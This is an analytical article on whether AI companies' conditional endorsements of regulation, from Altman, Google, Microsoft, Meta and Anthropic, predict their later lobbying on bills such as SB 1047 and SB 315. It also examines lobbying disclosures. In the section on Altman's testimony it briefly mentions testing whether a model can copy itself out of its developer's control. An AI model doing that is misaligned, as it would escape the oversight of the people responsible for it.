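# Do conditional corporate endorsements of AI regulation predict later lobbying?

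## What a conditional endorsement is, and why its predictive value is disputed

A conditional endorsement of AI regulation is a company's public statement that it supports regulation if the rules meet requirements it names or plainly implies. The large AI companies have made many such statements since 2023, usually asking for rules that are federal, narrow, or confined to the most powerful systems. People disagree about whether these statements predict what a company will do once a legislature takes up a bill, and the usual example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", as Cheddar reported. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on the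 developers of such systems (OpenAI, 2024).

SB 1047 was not the law Altman had asked for. He had proposed licences and a national or global agency, whereas SB 1047 was a state bill with no licensing. It would have required developers to write safety protocols, answer to California's attorney general and keep the means to shut a model down, and it would also have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. Altman could therefore oppose the bill without contradicting his earlier proposal.

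Altman's licensing proposal did not ask states to stay out, but OpenAI wrote in its letter that regulation of the most advanced models must be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". A condition spelled out only in a letter opposing a bill may explain the opposition, but nobody could have used it to predict the letter. Wiener took a harsher view. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies policing weapons risks and warned that engineers would leave California, but said little against the duties themselves. This could mean that the federal condition was sincere and OpenAI objected to which legislature was acting rather than to the bill's content, or that the condition was simply the most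 respectable objection available. One company's conduct on one bill cannot settle which interpretation is correct.

### The terms

A *condition* is a requirement attached to an endorsement. Some conditions, such as a requirement that the law be federal, can be checked against a bill's text, but others can't. Fortune (2025) compared Altman's 2023 appearance with his return to the Senate in May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Almost any legal duty takes up some staff time, so a company could invoke that condition against almost any bill or against none.

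A *binding bill* is a proposed law that would put enforceable duties on AI developers. The restriction to binding bills matters because companies readily support other kinds of measure. In its SB 1047 letter, OpenAI listed three federal bills it had supported. They would have given congressional backing to a government AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education, but none would have required OpenAI to do anything. Meta and Microsoft are on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*, which also covers the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let companies apply for relief from existing federal rules. Counting such cases as support for regulation makes the companies look more consistent than they are.

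*Lobbying* means any effort, made directly or through someone the company pays, to change what legislators or officials do about a bill. It includes letters, private meetings, testimony and draft amendments. Much of it runs through *trade associations*, which are funded by member companies but lobby in their own names. An association and a leading developer can take opposite sides. In 2026, Illinois considered SB 315, which would require yearly outside audits. The Springfield Business Journal reported that the association TechNet told a committee it was "concerned" about private auditors making "highly subjective determinations", while OpenAI and the rival developer Anthropic supported the bill. Three more associations opposed it outright, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company may therefore praise a bill while its membership dues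 help fund an association's campaign against it.

*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. It makes the most common condition, that rules be federal, ambiguous. A company that asks for a federal standard may want Congress to impose duties, or it may mainly want to stop states from regulating. In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, which would have stopped the states without imposing federal duties.

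### What "predict" has to mean

To say that an endorsement predicts conduct is to make a comparison. The thing to forecast is one company's conduct on one bill, a *company–bill pair*. A forecaster who has never read a word the company published can still guess from the *base rate*, which is how often companies oppose binding bills whatever they said beforehand. The endorsement has predictive value only if knowing about it improves on that guess. Writing O for opposition and E for an earlier conditional endorsement, the requirement is that

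P(O | E) ≠ P(O).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies oppose 70 of every 100 binding bills. If companies that gave a conditional endorsement also oppose 70, the endorsement doesn't help predict their lobbying, even though they could cite the 30 bills they supported as evidence that it does. If they oppose 50, the endorsement predicts less opposition than usual, although an endorser is still as likely to oppose a bill as to support it. If they oppose 85, the endorsement predicts more opposition than usual.

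A stricter test is whether the endorsement improves a forecast made by someone who has read the bill, since a forecaster can already infer a good deal from the bill's contents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with international rules and found that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. A company that endorses light regulation and later welcomes a light bill may therefore be doing only what every company would do.

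A more serious problem is that nearly every large AI company has at some point said it favours the right sort of regulation. If all of them had, P(E) would be 1 and P(O | E) would equal P(O), so an endorsement alone couldn't separate companies that will support a bill from those that won't. Any predictive information would have to come from how specific the statement was, when the company made it, and above all which conditions it attached.

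It helps to ask separately whether an endorsement predicts support for later bills and whether its conditions predict the company's reasons for opposing them. A company that endorsed regulation might later oppose nine bills in ten, each for exactly the reason it had given in advance. The endorsement would then be a poor predictor of support, but its conditions would predict the company's objections very well. Someone drafting a bill may find that more useful than a prediction of whether the company will support it.

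However, matching conditions to objections can mislead when the wording is common. OpenAI complained in 2024 of "a patchwork of state laws". Two years later Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of a federal AI bill, promoted the bill as the alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork", in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Finding such a phrase in both a company's endorsement and its later opposition proves little, since it would probably have turned up in the opposition anyway. A better test is whether opposition fades when a bill meets the condition and appears when a bill plainly violates it, as should happen if the condition was sincere.

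OpenAI's record on that test supports neither camp. In 2024 it said that regulation of the most advanced models should be left to the federal government, but it later endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a state law that governs those models and has an audit requirement beyond anything in California's or New York's statutes. A forecaster who took the 2024 condition literally and a cynic who expected opposition to any binding bill would both have been wrong. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the law closely tracks the other two states' statutes and lets developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, if one is created. So OpenAI's real condition may have been uniform rules rather than federal ones, or it may have changed its mind.

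### The companies and the bills

Five companies matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are primarily AI developers. Google builds the Gemini models, Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sells its own AI products, and Meta, which owns Facebook, also trains large models. Amazon, a cloud provider and Anthropic investor, is involved mainly through trade associations, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, mainly through a few public positions. CSIS notes that largely the same companies have advised regulators on every one of these frameworks. Researchers can therefore follow one company from bill to bill, but the sample is small, and five companies' positions on a dozen related bills are hardly independent observations.

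Companies that endorse regulation do not all stand to lose the same things. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were drafting a bill in September 2026 to cover only the most capable models, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. Confining rules to the most powerful systems would leave those three regulated but exempt a company with less capable models, even if all of them asked for it in the same words.

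Lawmakers usually draw that line by computing power. The three state laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and put the heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same computing threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The EU AI Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models usable for many tasks, and its strictest tier starts at 10²⁵ operations. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit but, according to the law firm Cooley, left the general-purpose duties on schedule.

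In Congress, the FRONTIER Act followed a June draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

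| Law or bill | Main content | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Duties by level of risk, plus duties on general-purpose models | In force; general-purpose duties since August 2025, high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocols, shutdown capability, duties on computing providers | Governor Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
| Federal moratorium (2025) | Ten-year bar on state AI legislation | Congress dropped it, 2025 |
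| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Newsom signed it, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Governor Hochul signed it, December 2025; amended version takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Safety frameworks and outside audits | Pending, June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Safety frameworks, audits optional | Pending, June 2026 |
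| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Safety frameworks and yearly outside audits | Governor Pritzker signed it, 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits a year later |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Three-year preemption of state laws on AI development | Discussion draft; sponsors reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Federal safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports, some preemption | In the House; no floor action by 17 September 2026 |
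| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, preemption | No public text by 14 September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing yet to a fair test of whether companies that make federal rules a condition of their support will back them, because it is federal, narrow and binding. TechNet conditionally endorsed regulation but not the bill, responding that "America needs a federal framework" and welcoming "the continued evolution of the conversation".

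### Who needs the answer

Legislators have the most at stake, because they give up provisions to win a company's support. Suppose a bill as drafted is worth V to its sponsor and has probability p₀ of becoming law, and cutting a provision worth c raises that probability to p₁. The cut is worthwhile only if p₁(V − c) is greater than p₀V. A sponsor who gives up a third of the bill's value therefore needs the probability of passage to rise by more than half, say from 40 per cent to above 60. Meeting the company's conditions might achieve that if they were sincere, but otherwise the sponsor has weakened the bill and still faces the same lobbyists.

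Sponsors often make concessions to win endorsements. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, which was dropped during months of negotiation under what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls heavy industry influence. Illinois kept its audit requirement and still had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a sponsor there would not have needed to cut it to win over those two companies. Concessions do sometimes win support. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed its preemption of state law over seven weeks of consultation, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases. But Public Knowledge does not face a company's compliance costs, so companies may not respond to concessions the same way.

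Legislators also cite endorsements to support their arguments. In a November 2025 letter against preempting state laws, the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) cited approving statements about SB 53 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as evidence that leading companies thought California was on the right track. OpenAI's statement praised what California "has created", wording that treats the law as finished. A company gives up very little by praising a law it can no longer stop, and the praise doesn't show how the company behaved while the bill could still be amended.

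Journalists want to know whether a new call for regulation is news or routine. Investors want to know in advance which rules a company will accept and which it will spend money to defeat, because some rules put much more at risk than others. Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company with revenue above $500 million, whereas a federal power to block a model's release could delay its main product. Researchers who study corporate influence want the same forecast because, if public statements don't help predict lobbying, studies that take a company's policy position from its blog posts are measuring the wrong thing.

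## Recording an endorsement and sorting its conditions

An endorsement's predictive value lies mainly in its conditions, so someone has to write them down before looking at what the company did next. A reader who already knows that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that Congress should handle the issue will tend to read that objection into Altman's earlier statements. Ideally, one person lists the conditions and dates the list, and another looks up the lobbying.

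### Taking down the statement

The record should start from the full text, including questions and answers. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, where Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and critic of the industry. Altman's remark about taking a licence away comes from his answer to Senator John Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman named a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities (such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control) and independent audits. A reader who stopped at this answer would record three requests and hardly any conditions.

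Later in the hearing, Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with such an agency. Altman replied that it could "slow down American industry" and let China or another country move ahead. His 2025 request for regulation that would not slow companies down therefore repeated a condition already in the 2023 transcript, though his emphasis had changed and Fortune described the request as very different from his 2023 appearance. Companies also attach conditions in follow-up letters and in comments to federal agencies, so a complete record includes those too.

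Transcripts need checking. Hendrix calls his a rush transcript and tells readers to confirm quotations against the video. In two places it prints Altman's replies under Senator Josh Hawley's name. In one of them, Altman responds to Hawley's suggestion that Congress let injured people sue AI companies, and says "definitely yes" to clearer laws on the technology and consumer protection. Anyone who collected only the passages labelled as Altman's would miss this reply. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, is the safer source for exact wording.

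An endorsement's date can also be recorded wrongly. OpenAI's web copy of the prepared statement, Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, is headed "Submitted: June 22, 2023", which is the date of his written answers to senators' follow-up questions, five weeks after the hearing. The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June, so using the date in the heading would wrongly place the testimony after that vote.

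The record should also show who was speaking, to whom, and whether anyone had prompted the remark. Altman raised licensing himself in his opening statement, but Senator Lindsey Graham introduced the idea of an agency that could revoke licences. Altman agreed, and used the phrase with Kennedy only afterwards. His agreement may have been sincere, but he was responding to a senator whose goodwill he wanted, so it is weaker evidence than his licensing proposal of what OpenAI would have asked for unprompted.

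The strength of the wording also matters. In his opening statement, Altman said that the government "might consider" licensing and testing, but he told Kennedy what he would do. In June, Altman wrote in *Questions for the Record* (2023) that OpenAI supported "the development of registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models. That reply, also to Kennedy, mentions neither a new agency nor independent audits. It is best to record both answers to Kennedy with their dates, because nobody can tell in advance which one the company will later treat as its position.

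Support for a named rule belongs in a separate column from support for "regulation". Later in 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined an AI law, and Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* described many of the company's principles as "embraced by the Blumenthal-Hawley framework". This is much more specific than a general call for rules, since anyone can compare the outline with a later bill. Still, it credits the senators with agreeing with Microsoft, and Microsoft also hoped they would make more room for AI's opportunities. The praise is also for an outline, which imposes no duties and would still have to be turned into a bill.

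Finally, the record has to distinguish a company's requests from its conditions. A bill breaches a condition only if it contains something the company ruled out or omits something it called essential. If omitting any requested feature also counted, almost every bill would look like a breach, because legislatures rarely adopt a company's whole list.

### Seven kinds of condition

Conditions about the *level of government* concern who makes the rules. Altman told the Senate that "the US should lead here and do things first", with international standards to follow. A company that says this may want a federal law, may want the states to wait for Congress, or may want Congress to permanently bar states from making their own rules. Only the last two positions give it a reason to oppose a state bill, and that reason applies to every state bill, because no amendment can turn a state bill into a federal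 law.

Altman's 2023 testimony doesn't clearly set a federal-only condition. Marcus raised the problem of differing state rules, imagining separate requirements in Missouri and California. Altman then said he wanted to "echo support" for what Marcus had said, but went on to talk only about international standards. A coder who knew about OpenAI's 2024 letter would probably record a federal-only condition here, but the testimony alone doesn't settle whether Altman opposed separate state rules.

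*Scope* conditions limit which systems a law covers. In the policy blueprint *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president Brad Smith (2023) wanted to leave alone "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today" and license a small number of highly capable ones. A bill that put licensing duties on ordinary models would breach that condition. IBM's Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Both companies had asked for targeted regulation, but a bill aimed only at the most powerful models would meet Microsoft's condition and breach IBM's.

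A scope condition is easier to check when it is based on computing power than when it is based on a model's capabilities. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, although lawmakers would have to change it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. A reader can find a computing threshold in a bill's text, but applying a capability threshold requires tests that a regulator may not yet have written. A threshold based on persuasion could also cover a great many chatbots.

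Another group of conditions concerns *who carries the duty*, usually the developer of a model or the business that applies it. In his written answers, Altman wanted "AI services, companies who build on AI services, and users themselves" to share responsibility for the choices each controls. A bill that made the developer responsible for everything anyone did with its model would violate this condition. A bill that put the whole burden on the hospital or bank using the model would, strictly, violate it too, though an AI developer is less likely to object.

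The *instrument* is the tool the law uses, such as a licence, a test, a disclosure or an audit. Altman asked for licences and audits, but a bill requiring only disclosure would not have breached anything he said. He did rule out a fixed pause. Asked about a six-month halt to training more powerful models, he said safety standards were the right approach and "not a calendar clock pause". A bill imposing a fixed moratorium would therefore breach that condition, but a bill could still stop a particular model until it passed a safety test.

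*Enforcement and liability* conditions cover what happens to a company that breaks the rules or causes harm. *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Google's white paper of May 2023, called for "proportionate penalties" with "reasonable opportunities to cure issues". A bill that imposed immediate fines and gave companies no time to fix problems would breach the condition on cure, but people could dispute whether its penalties were proportionate. "No liability before harm occurs" is stricter than either condition and resembles what Anthropic asked for in its 2024 letters on SB 1047. A bill would breach it by letting a state attorney general sue over an inadequate safety plan before anyone was hurt.

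Companies also ask for *consistency with other laws*. Altman wrote that new liability rules "would need to be harmonized with these existing laws", meaning those for fields such as health, finance and education. A bill fails this condition if it imposes a duty that conflicts with another law. A bill that only overlaps with another law is harder to judge, but one practical sign of consistency is whether it accepts compliance with an equivalent regime, as Illinois's SB 315 does for a future federal standard.

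The surrounding text can change the meaning here, too. Google's white paper warned against "fragmented or differentiated treatment of AI applications based on geography" in a recommendation about trade agreements, so the phrase refers to differences between countries. Out of context, it sounds like an objection to state laws. Google may well have disliked differences between American states for the same reasons, but the white paper is poor evidence of that.

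Conditions about *timing and evidence* concern when rules should start and what lawmakers should know first. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people across most kinds of work, and his written answers also limited licences to future generations of the most capable models. A bill licensing models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, would not have met this condition. Developers have since released far stronger models, so OpenAI couldn't fairly cite that part of its 2023 position to oppose a bill today. The record of a timing condition should therefore include the event that would satisfy it.

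Smith wrote that defining dangerous capabilities would take more research, but he proposed starting with a computing threshold in the meantime. Microsoft therefore could not later argue, without contradicting him, that lawmakers should wait until the science was settled.

### Checkable and elastic conditions

A condition is *checkable* if readers of a bill who don't know the company's view of it would agree on whether the bill breaches the condition. It is *elastic* if they would have to guess. "No liability before harm occurs" is checkable, since a reader can look for penalties that apply earlier. "Must not stifle innovation" is elastic. So is Altman's concern that smaller firms should not be "unduly burdened with unnecessary regulation", because the speaker decides what counts as "unduly" or "unnecessary". His written answer on liability warns against rules that are too restrictive or too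 lax, which leaves almost any bill open to objection.

Coders can measure the difference. Two of them read the same set of bills separately and mark each as a breach or not. Some agreement will happen by luck, so the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, removes it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of bills on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In an invented example, there are 20 bills and chance agreement is 0.5. If the coders agree about pre-harm liability on 17 of the bills, κ is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.7, which is respectable. If they agree about stifling innovation on only 11, κ is 0.1, and their judgments provide very little information about the bills.

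An elastic condition is harder to test than a checkable one. Let B mean that a bill breaches the condition and O, as before, that the company opposes the bill. If the condition is checkable, a researcher can determine from the bill's text whether B is true, and then check whether P(O | B) is higher than P(O | not B).

With an elastic condition, nobody can tell whether B holds until the company announces its position. The company then calls the bills it opposes stifling and the ones it supports sensible. P(O | B) is therefore 1 and P(O | not B) is 0 whatever the company does, so the condition always matches its conduct but can't help predict it. Blumenthal described this pattern at the end of the May 2023 hearing, when he recalled industries that say "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules" and turn out to dislike every rule. He added that he thought the willingness in the room that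 day was genuine.

An elastic condition can still be somewhat useful if the coder chooses a specific test for it in advance. For Altman's concern about smaller firms, a reasonable test is whether the bill exempts developers below a stated revenue or computing threshold. The coder should record this test as their own interpretation, because the company never agreed to it and may say the exemption is too small.

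A condition that Congress must act first is easy to check, but every state bill breaches it, so state bills provide no variation to learn from. Suppose one company sincerely wants federal rules, while another opposes binding rules generally and finds the federal argument convenient. If each would oppose a state bill with probability 0.95, an observer can't use that opposition to distinguish them. Now suppose Congress takes up a binding bill that meets the company's other conditions, and the sincere company would oppose it with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.9. Opposition to that bill would triple the odds that the federal condition was a pretext. These probabilities are also invented, but they illustrate why an observer may learn less about a federal-first condition from a dozen state fights than from one serious federal bill.

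### The endorsements of 2023

Altman, Google and Microsoft set out their positions within nine days in May 2023 and were responding to one another, so their statements are not independent evidence of what the industry wanted.

Three days after Altman spoke, Google's president of global affairs wrote in a post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well" (Walker, 2023). The first half is an endorsement of regulation in general. The second adds a condition vague enough to justify supporting or opposing any bill. Walker introduced the line with "As we've said before", and days later Business Insider's *Google's CEO Sundar Pichai says AI is 'too important not to regulate'* (2023) reported that Google's chief executive had used it in his own article. A researcher who counted each appearance would record several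 endorsements from Google, when it had made one and repeated it.

The white paper published with Walker's post is far more useful. It proposes that existing regulators apply and update the rules for their own sectors, and it treats a system as high-risk if its intended application could significantly harm people or property, or put access to essential services at risk. Such systems would need documentation and a risk assessment by independent experts, who could be internal or external. Companies would disclose the results, subject to protection for trade secrets. A bill that imposed duties based on training compute, whatever the model's intended use, would conflict with that definition of high risk. A bill requiring outside auditors would go beyond what Google offered, though the paper doesn't rule them out.

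Smith's blueprint followed on 25 May. He cited Google's paper with approval on the role of existing regulators, and also endorsed Altman's call for licensing and a new agency to run it. He could do both because he divided the industry into layers. Applications such as a bank's lending tool would fall mainly under existing law. Developers of the most capable models would need a licence, which might require advance notice of large training runs and testing by internal and external experts. The data centres running those models would also need licences, and in some cases their operators would have to know who was using the models.

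This is an unusually demanding endorsement, since Microsoft runs such data centres and would have carried some of the duties itself. It is also specific enough that anyone could cite the blueprint against Microsoft if the company later objected to a bill because it required large cloud operators to identify their customers. But the blueprint mixes proposed laws with voluntary promises, such as an annual transparency report, and with a proposal that suppliers of critical AI systems to the US government certify their own compliance with a federal risk framework. The voluntary promises and the self-certification proposal belong elsewhere in the record, because they are weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat a binding bill.

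Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), he warned that malicious actors could use AI to make biological weapons more easily. He recommended policies to secure the AI supply chain and called for testing of the most powerful systems, with government funding to support it. The clearest condition is the scope of the testing, which he limited to the most powerful systems. Coders should record the funding as a request rather than a condition, unless he said that Anthropic would oppose compulsory tests without it. The recommendations don't specify who would enforce the tests or what the penalties would be, so they gave forecasters little basis for predicting Anthropic's response to a bill that did.

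Meta is the hardest of the five to code because its best-known position defended a practice. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a language model, and let people download and run the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) themselves. Meta argued that openness makes AI safer because more outsiders can find and fix problems. This argument implies a condition that the law must leave developers free to release their weights. A bill would breach that condition if it required a licence for release, or if it made developers keep the power to shut down copies that other people hold. Because the condition is implied, it should count for less in the record than one the company stated outright.

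Altman also wanted room for less capable open models, but his proposal would have required a licence for powerful ones. Smith went further and wanted licensed models to run only in licensed data centres, which nobody can ensure once the weights are free to download. A bill copied from Microsoft's blueprint would therefore have breached Meta's condition, and its licences based on a model's general capability would have been hard to reconcile with Google's definition of high risk. Even if all five companies were sincere, no bill could have satisfied them all, so some opposition from companies that had endorsed regulation was inevitable.

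| Company and speaker | Date | Conditions | Bill features that would breach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | 16 May and 22 June 2023 | Licences only for future, highly capable models; no fixed pause; shared liability; harmony with existing laws; no undue burden on small firms (elastic); no slowing of US industry (elastic) | Licences for models of GPT-4's strength; a moratorium on training; developer liability for everything users do; duties that conflict with sector laws; for the elastic conditions, no particular feature |
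| Google (Walker and white paper) | 19 May 2023 | High risk defined by application; chance to cure violations; protection of trade secrets; common approach across countries; regulation done "well" (elastic) | Duties triggered by training compute alone; fines with no cure period; forced disclosure of trade secrets; national rules that depart from shared standards; for "well", no particular feature |
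| Microsoft (Smith) | 25 May 2023 | Licences only for highly capable models and their data centres; existing law for most applications; duties divided by role | Licences for ordinary models; new rules for applications that existing law already covers; all duties on one layer of the industry |
| Meta (company position) | July 2023 | Freedom to release model weights (implied) | Licences for release; a duty to control downloaded copies; developer liability for versions that others have modified |
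| Anthropic (Amodei) | 25 July 2023 | Testing aimed at the most powerful systems (implied) | The same testing duties for much weaker systems |

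## Finding and classifying what the company did afterwards

Lobbying disclosures in the US and EU show how much companies spend and which bills they discuss, but rarely which side they take. Researchers usually have to find a company's position in a letter or in a legislature's list of supporters and opponents, so the disclosures are mainly useful for showing them where to look.

### A federal report, line by line

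US law requires companies that employ federal lobbyists to report their lobbying every quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is one of the more detailed examples. On line 13, a company gives a good-faith estimate of its total lobbying expenses, and on line 14 it picks one of three accounting methods. Two of the methods use definitions from tax law, so two companies' totals may not cover the same activities. The form has no line for dividing the total among bills.

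The next pages repeat the same questions for each subject area. Line 15 is for a three-letter subject code, and Anthropic used seven, covering computing, science, defence, health care, consumer safety, energy and labour. Line 16 is for "specific lobbying issues". Under computing, Anthropic listed nine broad topics, a Commerce Department rule on AI exports, the federal budget, the annual defence bill and twelve numbered bills. Beside one of the twelve, H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Anthropic wrote "matters related to export controls and distillation" (distillation means training one model on another's outputs).

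None of these entries includes a position, and the form has no field for one. The law requires bill numbers where practicable but not the company's opinion of the bills. A reader with only this report couldn't tell whether Anthropic wanted Congress to pass, amend or drop the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Line 17 lists the institutions contacted (both houses of Congress, the White House, Commerce and the Treasury) but doesn't name any officials or give dates. Line 18 lists the lobbyists, including seven under computing, and gives the former government jobs of those who are new. Anthropic's first-quarter filing (2026) listed three new lobbyists, including a former White House liaison to the Senate. Line 19 covers the interests of foreign entities.

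In these reports, Anthropic's list under science repeats its computing list word for word, so a script that counts mentions would count every bill at least twice. Comparing quarters is risky too. Anthropic named three numbered bills in the first quarter and twelve in the second, which could mean that it lobbied on more bills, that Congress had introduced more, or that someone filled in the form more carefully.

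The biggest gap in the report is the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft on preemption. Anthropic didn't name it, although it was probably the quarter's most important federal proposal for the company. Anthropic could have named the draft without a bill number, as it did with the AI National Security Safeguards Act. It may not have lobbied on the draft, or it may have included that work under the broad phrase "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

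OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 contains much less information. OpenAI spent $890,000 and contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor Departments. The report lists no bills, and its whole entry under computing is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

Outside lobbying firms file their own reports for each client, which can fill some of the gaps. ProPublica's lobbying database includes 2024 filings in which a firm working for OpenAI named specific bills, one of them sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that were missing from OpenAI's own report. So it helps to search for a company both as a filer and as a client.

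### What the spending totals measure

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a company record for lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026 and broke it in the second. The first-quarter figures below come from Anthropic's own filing, the Revolving Door Project for OpenAI, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) for Meta and Google. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except for Anthropic's exact figure, which comes from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

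| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Some of the subjects disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, defence procurement, AI safety standards |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
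| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | Children's safety online, copyright, chips, workforce training |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter.

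The $7.5 million isn't comparable with the figures in the table. A 23 per cent rise implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter total $4.42 million, including $1.25 million from Nvidia. POGO probably added the reports of outside lobbying firms. A company's own total should already include what it pays those firms, so adding their reports may count some of the money twice.

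Similar discrepancies occur for single companies. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic's spending for the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, but the company's report, as listed on the filings site LegiList, gives $840,000. Anthropic filed twice for the second quarter of 2025, first reporting $910,000 and then $920,000. The amended report replaces the first, so anyone adding up the filings has to exclude the original.

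Even a correct total doesn't show which direction a company was pushing. If F is what it spent in favour of binding AI rules, A what it spent against them and X what it spent on everything else, the filing contains only

F + A + X.

X can be very large. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter as it had a year earlier, but Axios connected the increase with the company's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, and the company's second-quarter report adds Commerce and the Treasury to the offices it contacted. A company in that position would spend more on lobbying even if no safety bill existed. Meta's total also includes lobbying for its social media business.

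Industry-wide counts have the same limitation. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025 (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, and that some of the spending came from music-industry groups opposing the AI companies.

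Lobbyists' names don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill either. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the first quarter, 30 of them at firms that represented at least two of the six. If two clients disagreed about a bill, a meeting with their shared lobbyist could have been on behalf of either.

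A federal lobbying report can show that a company was active. If the report lists a bill on which the company has no public position, the company was at least paying attention to the bill, and a researcher has reason to look for a letter stating its position.

### State and European records

Companies that lobby the state of California file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State. These reports list bills and payments but, like the federal ones, don't give positions. The positions appear in the analyses that legislative staff write before a hearing, which usually end with a list of the organizations that registered support or opposition. These lists are the most useful public record in any of the places covered here for coding company–bill pairs, because each company registered its own position on a specific bill.

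However, each committee analysis lists positions on the bill as it stood before that hearing, and both the text and the company's view may change afterwards. OpenAI sent its letter against SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, after the bill had left its last committee. Anyone who relied on the committee analyses alone would have recorded OpenAI as taking no position on the bill. The search therefore has to include the later floor analyses and letters to the governor.

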